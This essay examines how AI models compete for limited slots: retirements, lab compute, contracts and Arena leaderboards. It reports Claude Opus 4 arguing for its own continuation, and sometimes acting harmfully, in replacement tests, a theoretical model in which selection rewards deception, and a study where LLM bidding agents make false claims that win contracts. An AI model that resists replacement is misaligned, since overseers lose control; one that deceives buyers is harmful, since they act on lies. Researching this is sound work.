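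### Does a new model displace an old one?

Companies face a similar choice about whether to keep or discard old models when they release a new one. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grows "roughly linearly" with the number of models, so the company has to retire old ones to offer new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of its models and their retirement dates, says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". This suggests soft selection, with models competing for a limited number of places.

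The dates on the list suggest that the limit is flexible. Developers could use ten Claude models at the start of 2026. By December 3, they had lost access to eight of those and gained 16 new ones, for a total of 18. Without the retirements there would have been 26, so the retirements may well have made room for new models, but clearly not every new model needed an old one's place.

The number of models a company runs may also be a poor measure of the compute it uses. Suppose an old model's users keep ten servers busy, and the company holds two more ready for sudden demand. If the company retires the model and the users move to a newer one that needs the same compute, their work still takes ten servers, so the company saves only the two spares. If the newer model needs 50% more compute for the same work, it takes 15 servers, and the retirement frees none. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), an article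 from a Chinese technology outlet, points out that newer models tend to use more tokens for reasoning, which makes a forced move expensive for customers too.

Readers raised a related objection in the comments on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*. One expected most of the cost to come from answering millions of users, so a rarely used model should be cheap to keep available. Another asked how OpenAI could offer around 100 models to developers if each were expensive to keep. The objection is reasonable, but each model does need some spare capacity and engineering time. Anthropic's statement gives no figures for either, so it is hard to say how much of them retiring a model frees.

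OpenAI gives different reasons in its *Deprecation notice* to developers, which says that retiring a set of older models in 2026 will improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. The two reasons imply different kinds of selection. A model retired for being unreliable has failed a fixed standard and would have been retired even without a successor, whereas one retired to shorten the list has lost its place to the models that remain.

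The menus can also differ within one company. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but left them available to developers. By then GPT-4o had already lost nearly all its use in ChatGPT to newer models. Fewer than 0.1% of users still chose it daily, according to Roya News' *ChatGPT decides to retire older models* (2026). OpenAI had also brought GPT-4o back once after an earlier retirement, so removal from the menu isn't always final.

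A model may stay in ChatGPT for only a short time. GPT-5.5 arrived in April 2026, and 新智元 reported that it would be removed on October 14 and users directed to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. By November 24, OpenAI had also set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 while it was introducing GPT-6.2. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that some users thought the replacement was worse. If they were right, the new model did not replace the old one because it was better for those users.

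Anthropic gives developers more time. Its list shows an earliest retirement date for each active model, generally a year after release, and the company promises at least 60 days' notice. A new model can therefore draw users from an older one on its first day, but it can't replace the older one on the list until much later. Age isn't the only criterion for retirement. Claude Haiku 4.5 is still active, although it is slightly older than Claude Opus 4.5, which will retire in January 2027.

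A delayed release would be a good test of displacement. If the developer keeps the old model running until its successor arrives, the successor displaced it. If the developer retires the old model on the original date anyway, it was probably failing some other standard.

Displacement also matters for safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left no ethical ones. Anthropic has since promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Retirement then reduces a model's running copies to zero but keeps its weights, from which new copies could be started. Claude Opus 3, which retired on January 5, 2026,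 was the first to go through the company's full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

### Dividing compute inside a laboratory

Models serving users also compete with research for chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. On any given day, extra chips for one team have to come from another team, from customers or from idle machines.

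The best-known dispute over compute concerns safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its new Superalignment team, which was to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

A reserve like this is meant to let safety projects compete with one another for the reserved chips without losing them to a successful product. However, the promise was for a share of the compute secured by a certain date, which is a fixed amount. If the company's total compute grew tenfold, the reserve would shrink from 20% of that total to 2%, even if it kept all its chips. A promise of 20% of all future compute would have grown with that total.

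A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can still increase the amount of research it does. If one project finds a way to run experiments with half the compute, every team that adopts the method can run twice as many. The inventors then help the teams they compete with for chips, at least until managers reassign the chips. So selection for chips can be completely soft within a laboratory even while its projects benefit from one another's results.

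Any extra compute a team gets this week has to come from someone else's share. Over longer periods, good results can enlarge the whole budget by bringing in revenue or persuading investors to pay for more chips. Companies have to order those chips and build data centers, so a successful product may not give everyone more compute until two years later. Growth in the world's compute supply also makes it easier for budgets to expand.

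### When AI systems design their successors

Harris models what could happen if people divide compute among AI programs that design their own successors. A program's fitness is the amount of compute that people allocate to its descendants. People control this allocation but not the designs. The model represents the designs by Q, a table giving the probability that each program produces each possible successor.

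Harris keeps separate accounts of each program's share, x, and its abundance, y, which is its amount before any division by the total. In each generation, the model multiplies a program's abundance by its fitness and distributes the result among its possible successors according to Q. Total abundance therefore grows by a factor equal to average fitness:

total next generation = average fitness × total now

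Suppose programs A and B each start with one unit of compute and always produce successors like themselves. A has a fitness of 2 and B a fitness of 1.

| Generation | A's abundance | B's abundance | Average fitness | B's share | B's compute if the total stays at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
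| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1.89 | 11% | 0.22 |

If the abundance columns represent actual compute, they describe hard selection, because B keeps its one unit whatever A does. A fixed budget adds a step that scales the amounts back down to a total of two units, so B loses compute to A. The shares are the same either way, as with the two coding assistants, so Harris's results about which programs take over also apply to a fixed budget. His results about total growth don't describe the compute available under such a budget.

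His central measure is the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which the abundance of a program's descendants grows per generation. A program that does badly at first can have the higher exponent. Suppose program C has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while D has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit each, C's lineage leads by 3 to 1 after one generation and 3 to 2 after two, but D's leads by 4 to 3 after three. The lineage exponents are 1 for C and 2 for D, so D's descendants eventually make up almost the whole population.

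A small fixed budget could prevent D's lineage from recovering. With only two indivisible slots, the lineage's share would be half a slot after the first generation, and it might disappear before its better descendants arrived. In the model, a share can become arbitrarily small and still recover, which isn't possible in real programs. Successive halving would probably drop D too, but an archive would keep it.

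Selection doesn't guarantee improvement in this model. If each program designed a single, slightly worse successor, fitness could fall towards zero. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and each program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies of itself, so bad redesigns can't eliminate a good design.

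Storing a retired model's weights doesn't meet the second condition, because a locked copy has to keep receiving compute. A weaker condition requires only a probability of at least η that a successor will be as fit as its parent. It guarantees long-run growth per generation of at least η times the highest reachable fitness, but average fitness can keep going up and down. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking can leave many useless programs in the population, because a newcomer may be so successful that its bad offspring outnumber all the older good programs.

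Harris also considers what happens if people reward programs partly for deceiving them. In his model, a program's fitness is the sum of one term for real capability and another for deception, and he assumes that programs pass on the two traits independently. Under the same two conditions, selection pushes both traits to their highest reachable values. This result depends heavily on the assumption that deception does not reduce capability. If the most deceptive programs were less capable, the population could settle on a compromise between the two. Harris suggests allocating compute by objective tests instead of human judgment. This could remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, though programs might still learn to exploit the tests.

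Under a fixed budget, honest programs would lose compute to equally capable deceptive ones, just as the careful agent lost copies to the unscrupulous one when there were only 200 slots. Harris's programs can't respond to one another, so his model doesn't show whether the honest lineage would copy the deception or either lineage would sabotage the other.

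## Contracts awarded to a single vendor

When only one company can win a contract, the best bidder gets all the work, even if its bid is only very slightly better than the next. Governments award many contracts this way and usually publish their rules for choosing, which private customers rarely do.

For a negotiated contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a US federal agency issues a request for proposals that lists its requirements and the factors it will use to compare bids. It rules out bids that fail a mandatory requirement and bidders it considers unable to do the work. This stage is hard selection because it applies a threshold. The agency then picks the best of the remaining bids, which is soft selection by ranking.

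The agency may also shortlist proposals before negotiating. The shortlist used to consist of "all of the most highly rated proposals" and now consists of those the contracting officer considers "best suited for further negotiation" (Koses, 2025, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*). Under either wording, an adequate proposal can miss the shortlist because others are better.

### Price, quality and the number of winners

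Agencies can combine thresholds and rankings in several ways. The government is rewriting the FAR, and agencies already use the new text through temporary orders called deviations. The law firm Crowell & Moring has published a comparison of the old and new wording, which includes the following approaches:

| Approach | Threshold | What decides among bids that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest price technically acceptable | Minimum technical standard | Lowest price |
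| Highest technically rated | Fair and reasonable price | Best technical rating |
| Tradeoff | Mandatory requirements | A judgment that weighs price against quality |
| Award to every qualifying bidder | Qualifications | Nothing, until the agency places orders |

In a tradeoff, an agency can pay more for a better bid if the benefits merit the extra cost. People often call this a "best-value" award, although in the regulation best value is the goal of every approach.

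Under the lowest-price approach, a bid's technical quality only has to meet a minimum standard. Suppose the standard is 75 points, Company A scores 95 and bids $4 million, and Company B scores 80 and bids $5 million. B gains nothing by lowering A's score to 76. B wins if A's score falls below 75 or if B cuts its own price below $4 million.

AI contracts should rarely go to the lowest-priced bid that meets the minimum requirements. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) allows this method only when, among other conditions, a bid that exceeds the minimum would have little or no additional value. It also requires contracting officers to avoid the method as far as practicable for information technology services. When an agency uses another method, quality affects how bids rank as well as whether they qualify, so a bidder can gain when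 a rival loses enough points to fall below it.

An agency can also give contracts to several companies. *Subpart 16.5* of the FAR establishes a preference for doing so when the agency doesn't yet know how much it will buy. For some services, the Pentagon can announce that every qualifying bidder will get a contract, and can leave price out of that decision. But it then has to consider price when it places each order. Under this arrangement, companies face hard selection for the contract and soft selection for the work.

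The Pentagon's rule *216.504 Indefinite-quantity contracts* requires a senior official to justify a large award to a single vendor by determining that the expected orders are so closely related that only one source can "efficiently perform the work".

### Two bids

Suppose company A's bid scores 80 and company B's scores 78. If the agency awards a single contract to the best bid, B can win by raising its own score three points, to 81, or by lowering A's three points, to 77. The table shows how much B receives under three rules, each of which involves either $10 million contracts or a $10 million budget.

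| Rule | No change | B rises to 81 | A falls to 77 | A falls to 74 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One contract for the best bid | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| A separate contract for every bid above 75 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 million split equally among bids above 75 | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |

With a single award, B benefits equally from improving its own bid or sabotaging A's, but the agency benefits only if B improves. In that case, the agency gets a bid worth 81 instead of 80. If B instead lowers A's score with a false accusation, the agency gets B's bid, worth 78, rather than A's, worth 80.

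When every bid above 75 receives its own contract, B has no reason to harm A, even if it could disqualify A. Splitting a fixed sum equally among the qualifying bids gives B a reason again. Worse, once B has qualified, it earns nothing more by improving, so it can only gain by disqualifying A. Splitting the sum in proportion to scores would reward improvement, but only slightly. B would start with about $4.94 million and could reach about $5.03 million either by raising its own score three points or by lowering A's by the same amount.

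A third bidder can make sabotage less effective than improvement. If company C scores 79, B still wins by raising its own score to 81, but lowering A's score to 77 makes C the winner. To win by sabotage, B would have to lower both rivals' scores. Attacks in large contests are unprofitable for a similar reason, as bystanders get most of the benefit.

Real evaluations are less exact than this. Evaluators may use ratings such as "good" and "acceptable" instead of points, and a three-point change might not affect the rating.

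### The Pentagon's cloud contract

The Pentagon's JEDI project shows how much money can be at stake when only one company can win. JEDI was a plan to buy cloud computing (storage and processing power in a supplier's data centers) for the whole department. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, the Pentagon asked for bids in July 2018 and awarded the contract to Microsoft alone in October 2019. It was worth up to $10 billion.

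Amazon protested, disputing Microsoft's technical ability to do the work and arguing that President Trump's hostility to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had improperly influenced the decision. Oracle also raised legal objections and claimed that Amazon had improperly influenced the requirements, even though Amazon didn't win. A company that can shape the eligibility requirements may also be able to harm rivals by disqualifying them, without changing anything about their products.

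In April 2021 a court refused to dismiss Amazon's protest. The Pentagon canceled JEDI on July 6, before Microsoft could carry out the project as planned. Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported that the department intended to split the work between Microsoft and Amazon instead.

Amazon therefore gained from a challenge that did nothing to improve its own bid. Protests also expose real mistakes and unfair decisions, so Amazon's gain isn't proof of sabotage. It is also uncertain whether the protest caused the cancellation. The Pentagon said JEDI no longer met its needs, while CSIS also cites the prospect of further legal delays.

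The replacement was the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, or JWCC. The Pentagon at first thought that only Amazon and Microsoft could meet its requirements, but in December 2022 it gave contracts to Google and Oracle too. The four companies compete for individual orders under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total.

Selection is still soft under JWCC, because an order that goes to Microsoft can't also go to Amazon. But a company that loses one order can bid for the next, and a company gains far less by attacking a rival to win a $10 million order than to win a $10 billion contract.

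The Pentagon argued that its systems would work together properly only if they all used the same cloud. CSIS describes later military projects that undercut this argument by building software once and running it on several clouds. Using several suppliers can also protect against a failure at one of them, but only if the software can run on the others' systems. If it can't, a department with four contracts may still depend on a single supplier for each task.

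### Four AI developers, then an exclusion

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI separate contracts worth up to $200 million each. At this stage the arrangement resembled the rule that gives every qualifying bidder a contract, since Google's contract didn't reduce the limit on Anthropic's. However, $200 million was only the maximum for each company, and they could still compete for particular tasks.

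The Pentagon and Anthropic then disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The restrictions cover the military's own use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

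The designation works like an eligibility requirement, because no improvement in Claude's performance would make up for it. The buyer imposed it, so it isn't an example of one AI company attacking another. Still, rivals may have affected how firmly the Pentagon could insist on its terms. A buyer with three other suppliers under contract can reject the fourth more easily than a buyer with no alternative.

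Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a national-security risk.

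On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its main arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), are that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. As of October 14, Bot Mutiny had seen no government response or ruling on the request.

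Excluding one of four suppliers is close to the removal test, so it could show how much the others gain. In late February 2026, as the dispute came to a head, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. This is evidence that a rival gained access, but not that it took over Claude's work. Measuring the transfer would require data on which tasks Claude had been doing and which systems or people did them afterwards, though some may have stopped altogether.

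### AI agents that bid for contracts

AI agents can also write the bids. *Evolving Deception*, by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, simulated a market in which two agents competed for each contract. Each agent had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and timetable. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders told it and had to choose one. Another instance of GPT-4o checked the bids against the profiles for false claims.

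In one scenario, a clothing company needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither meets both requirements, so a client with a strict threshold would reject both. The simulated client couldn't reject both, and it judged bidders partly by whether they promised to meet the requirements. A false promise could therefore get a bidder past the threshold as well as improve its rank.

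The researchers had one bidder reflect on a five-round session and rewrite its instructions once, then compared its results before and after the rewrite. The table covers the 50 scenarios under instructions that neither permitted nor prohibited deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before → after | Turns with a false claim, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3 Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
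| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

After the revision, all six models won more often and made false claims more often. But it is hard to tell how much the lies helped, because the agents had already lied in at least 84% of sessions before they revised anything, and they rarely won then. The revision may also have made their bids more persuasive in other ways.

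If a client has to choose one of two bidders, their chances of winning should add up to 100%. But in the single-round contests used for the starting figures, no model won more than 12% of the time as the first bidder or 8% as the second, even when the researchers allowed deception. The paper doesn't explain what happened in the other contests, so readers can't treat the large increases as contracts taken from a rival.

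In a smaller test with ten scenarios, the researchers encouraged some agents to be honest. Gemini won every contract under this guidance, but it wasn't honest. By the paper's measure, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session with the guidance, compared with about 3.7 without it. The researchers interpret the increase as the greater rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but their measure counts deceptive claims.

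Strategies that agents learned when encouraged to deceive worked better in new situations. When agents applied a strategy from one scenario to nine others, the deceptive strategies of Gemini and Qwen won every time, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67% of the time. Human judges agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner in 96% of 50 sampled sessions, so people might have been deceived by the same bids.

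The bidders in this simulated market never had to deliver the work. A real company that promises a website in 14 days and takes 21 may be less likely to win its next contract, and the Pentagon has to evaluate past performance in negotiated technology purchases above $1 million. The simulation is therefore better evidence about buyers who see only the bids than about buyers who also consider how vendors performed on earlier contracts.

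### How long the winner keeps the slot

Under the FAR, contracts that let the Pentagon place orders as needed can initially run for up to five years, or ten in total with extensions. An agency head can approve a longer period in exceptional circumstances. A model may be on sale for only a year or two, so the winner of a ten-year AI contract is usually the company rather than a particular model, and the company can replace the model several times without another competition.

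Long contracts make each contest more important. Suppose a contract is worth $1 million a year and sabotaging the strongest rival costs $2 million. If the agency holds a new competition every year, the attack loses money unless the damage lasts. With a ten-year contract, it brings in $10 million. Frequent competitions also give a wronged bidder another chance, although each one takes time and money. Agencies can split a complicated purchase into phases and award each one separately, which lets them choose a vendor again without canceling a contract.

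Private customers also choose exclusive or default suppliers. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's AI models on Google's Gemini. Apple said it had concluded that Google's technology was the most capable foundation. Apple was choosing the best candidate for a single place, so a rival developer couldn't win it just by meeting a standard. But iPhone owners can still install ChatGPT or Claude, so a developer that loses the default position can still reach them.

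A bidder with other customers also has something to lose. Suppose a company has $200 million in other sales and could win a $10 million contract by spreading lies about a rival, with a 20% chance of being found out. It would then lose the contract and some of its other customers. The expected gain is $8 million, so lying is unprofitable if being found out would reduce the company's other sales by more than $40 million, or a fifth. A company that depends entirely on the one contract has no other sales to lose.

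## Top positions on leaderboards

Only one model can hold first place on a leaderboard, just as only one bidder can win a single-winner contract. But the contract itself brings work and money, whereas first place affects selection only if it leads people to use, buy or fund the model more.

Leaderboards can report a score, a rating or a rank. A score is the result on a fixed test, such as 80 correct answers out of 100. A rating is an estimate of strength calculated from head-to-head comparisons. A rank is a model's position in a list sorted by score or rating. Suppose model B is second, behind A and just ahead of C:

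| Event | B's test score | B's rating | B's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A improves | No change | Further below A's | 2nd |
| C improves and overtakes B | No change | Now below C's | 3rd |
| The organizers withdraw A | No change | Little or no change | 1st |
| The organizers withdraw C | No change | Little or no change | 2nd |

Rewarding a high test score is therefore hard selection, while rewarding a high rank is soft selection. Ratings are relative in a weaker sense, because when system A improves, the gap between A and B grows but the gap between B and C stays the same.

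### How ratings work

The best-known ratings come from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after each game. It now uses the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

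P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of comparisons, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

The calculation finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 correspond to a gap of about 70 points, so A is about 70 points above B and 141 above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

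This formula uses only the gaps between ratings, so the organizers have to fix the scale. If they hold the average rating constant, adding a strong new model lowers all the other ratings slightly. On a board with 427 models, a newcomer 400 points above the average would lower each of the other ratings by about one point.

### A seven-point lead

The main text board of Arena (2026) had 427 models and 9.2 million votes on November 22. The last column of this table gives the formula's results for Arena's ratings.

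| Rank | Model | Rating | How often Gemini 4 Carbon should beat it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 52.9% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 | 53.7% |
| 15 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1,493 | 54.9% |

Most users would struggle to notice these differences, which are barely detectable from votes. Distinguishing a 51.4% win rate from 50% by direct comparison takes about 4,600 votes. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of models on Arena typically have only tens or hundreds. Indirect comparisons through other models help but still leave ratings uncertain by several points.

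Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. In early September, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 ± 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1,505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The intervals run from 1,502 to 1,512 and from 1,501 to 1,509, so either model could have been the better one, but the list had to put one of them first.

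Two changes on the leaderboard that autumn show soft selection for rank. Muse Wonder was third with 1,511 points in the week to November 15. A week later, IT之家 again listed it at 1,511 points, but it was fourth because Gemini 4 Neon had joined with 1,513. Claude Fable 5 lost only three points between early September and late November but fell from first place to sixth, behind five models that had joined the leaderboard more recently.

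Fixed tests have a similar problem with luck. If several models are equally good, the one the questions happen to suit best comes first, so the winner's score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and estimated that this effect inflated the top score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, several models belonged in the leading group.

### What is first place worth?

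There is little published evidence on how much a model benefits from topping a leaderboard. Hays and colleagues argue that consumers, investors and AI companies treat Arena's rankings as a credible sign of quality. This makes a benefit plausible, but it doesn't show how many customers a model gains by moving from second place to first.

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) found that computer science researchers deeply distrusted leaderboards and chose models mainly through their peers, though they still used leaderboards as rough guides. Language-processing researchers felt pressure to compare their work with the top models, while researchers in human-computer interaction reported no such pressure.

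The closest evidence on sales comes from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They tracked model versions on the OpenRouter marketplace. After its first few weeks on sale, a version that was among the most capable at launch lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the share it lost over a year. (The market was growing so fast that its revenue in dollars barely fell.)

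Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another has about 15 times its share of use, if price and other measured features are the same. An increase in capability of a tenth of a standard deviation would then raise use by about 30%. In their equation, demand rises smoothly with capability, so a model that slightly overtakes the leader gains very few customers. But the equation has no term for being first, so it can't rule out an extra benefit from ranking first.

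A version's revenue share was typically about 23% lower in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared than in the four weeks before. It was still about 21% lower in the rare periods without a new rival, so timing doesn't isolate the effect of a rival's arrival either.

Investors respond to AI news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the extra return on stocks that tend to rise with AI was larger around major model releases. But a release can matter to investors without a top leaderboard rank, and a company's stock price isn't the same as funding for a particular model.

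Researchers can use near-ties to measure the value of first place. When two models are a point or two apart, luck largely decides which comes first. If, across many such pairs, the models that came first later gained more users than those that came second, rank itself would probably be the reason. Unless rank has some effect like this, a leaderboard does not select among models, even if developers compete hard to lead it.

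### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers behave as if a high position were valuable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and then published only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena.

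Private testing lets a developer pick its highest-scoring model, which may be better or just luckier. Suppose ten equally good models compete, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters three copies of its model, its chance rises to 25% (3 of 12 entries) and each rival's falls to 8.3%, although no model has changed. Hays and colleagues prove that extra copies can help a developer even when all of them appear publicly and every vote is honest.

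Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to Arena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper also simulates larger numbers of variants, but its reported results are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

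LMArena, Arena's operator, disputed the findings in a reply titled *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. In its own analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary noise.

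The operator is right about the noise, but a developer who can publish the luckier result benefits from it. Gaining 11 points raises a model's win rate against an equal from 50% to only 51.6%, but it can greatly improve the model's rank. On the November 2026 leaderboard, 11 points separated third place from tenth.

The second complaint was about data. Developers can learn from the prompts that Arena's users enter. Because each day brings a limited number of votes, the comparisons are slots too, and showing one model more often means showing others less. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

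*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that raising the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain with Arena's human voters. The objection is fair, although the paper reports that ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena's.

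LMArena also rejected the charge of favoritism. It said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the paper had wrongly implied 8.8%. The paper's total for open models is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Its lower figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models and excludes open-weight ones.

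### Changes to the rules

Llama 4 had already caused a separate dispute. Meta had entered a version on Arena that was customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operator said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customized, and promised to update its own policies.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several later changes. In July 2025 Arena began to give less weight to comparisons between models that appear often. In September it added a filter for users with statistically unusual voting patterns, and a "preliminary" label for models tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. This should make a lucky rating temporary, but a developer may still get publicity from a high debut. According to the changelog, withdrawing a model has little effect on other models' ratings because Arena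 still counts the votes from its past comparisons.

Hays and colleagues propose a further change, in which developers rank their own models before seeing the votes. If the votes contradict a developer's order, all the models involved get the lowest rating among them. Cohere would have had to rank one of its identical copies above the other. Half the time it would have picked the copy with 1,069 and kept that rating. Otherwise both copies would have received 1,052. The expected rating of its top copy would have been 1,060.5, the same as for a single copy chosen at random, so Cohere would have gained nothing by submitting the second copy.

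### Lowering a rival's rank

As with a single contract, a developer can reach first place by raising its own model's score or lowering the leader's, as long as no third model takes the lead. Studies of vote manipulation suggest that relatively few votes can move a model up the rankings, which pushes rivals down. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used a copy of Arena's historical data, with 1.7 million votes on 129 models, and found that hundreds of additional votes could raise a model's rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found the rankings vulnerable to dishonest voting, the choice of which models to enter, and the choice of prompts.

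*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that two votes can keep a model out of first place. Removing two votes from an Arena dataset, 0.003% of the total, moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. Both votes had gone against the version that moved up, and there was no suggestion of cheating.

These results come from old or relatively small datasets. *Leaderboard Hacking* predicts that manipulating a larger leaderboard would take more votes. Its main results depend on the attacker being able to tell which anonymous model is which. Arena's filters may catch some attempts. A new model with few votes is probably easier to push up or down than one with tens of thousands.

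Bettors, like developers, can have a motive to manipulate rankings. Struct, a site that tracks betting markets, lists a market on whether xAI would own Arena's top-rated model on November 30, 2025, with $514,000 traded. A bettor could profit from moving a model up or down even if the ranking didn't affect anyone's choice of AI.

### More boards and shorter leads

Topping a leaderboard is worth less when the lead is short, and leads have become shorter. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. On Arena, a Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took over the next day. Singh and colleagues suspect that such quick reversals happen because companies test several variants at once.

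The number of leaderboards has grown too. In November 2026 Arena listed 20, covering agents, text, programming, images and video. Some also have categories for particular occupations. More boards give more models a chance to lead, which is how Hays and colleagues explain why companies enter models that can't win overall. For example, OpenAI's open-weight models were clearly weaker than its best closed ones, but they still had a chance of leading among open-weight models.

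The same model can lead several lists, however. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena's main text board and in its software and IT category, though its lead in that category was a single point.

Adding leaderboards doesn't necessarily create more slots. Suppose 1,000 customers all choose the top model on one general board. If separate boards for coding and writing replace it, 600 customers may follow one and 400 the other, so there are two winners but still only 1,000 customers. A board for medical questions would add slots only if it persuaded new people to use AI or existing customers to use it more.

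Dividing customers by task can still change who competes with whom. Zhang and colleagues found that the most capable models lost half their share of programming use in about nine weeks but showed no average decline in translation, partly because customers kept adopting models for translation through most of each model's first year. Programmers can therefore leave an older model for a new one while translators stay, and a developer that leads in translation may have little to gain from competing with the leader in programming.

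## Growing demand for AI

Demand is growing for AI in general, not just for translation. If new customers keep arriving, one company can succeed without taking business from another, so selection among AI systems may be mostly hard.

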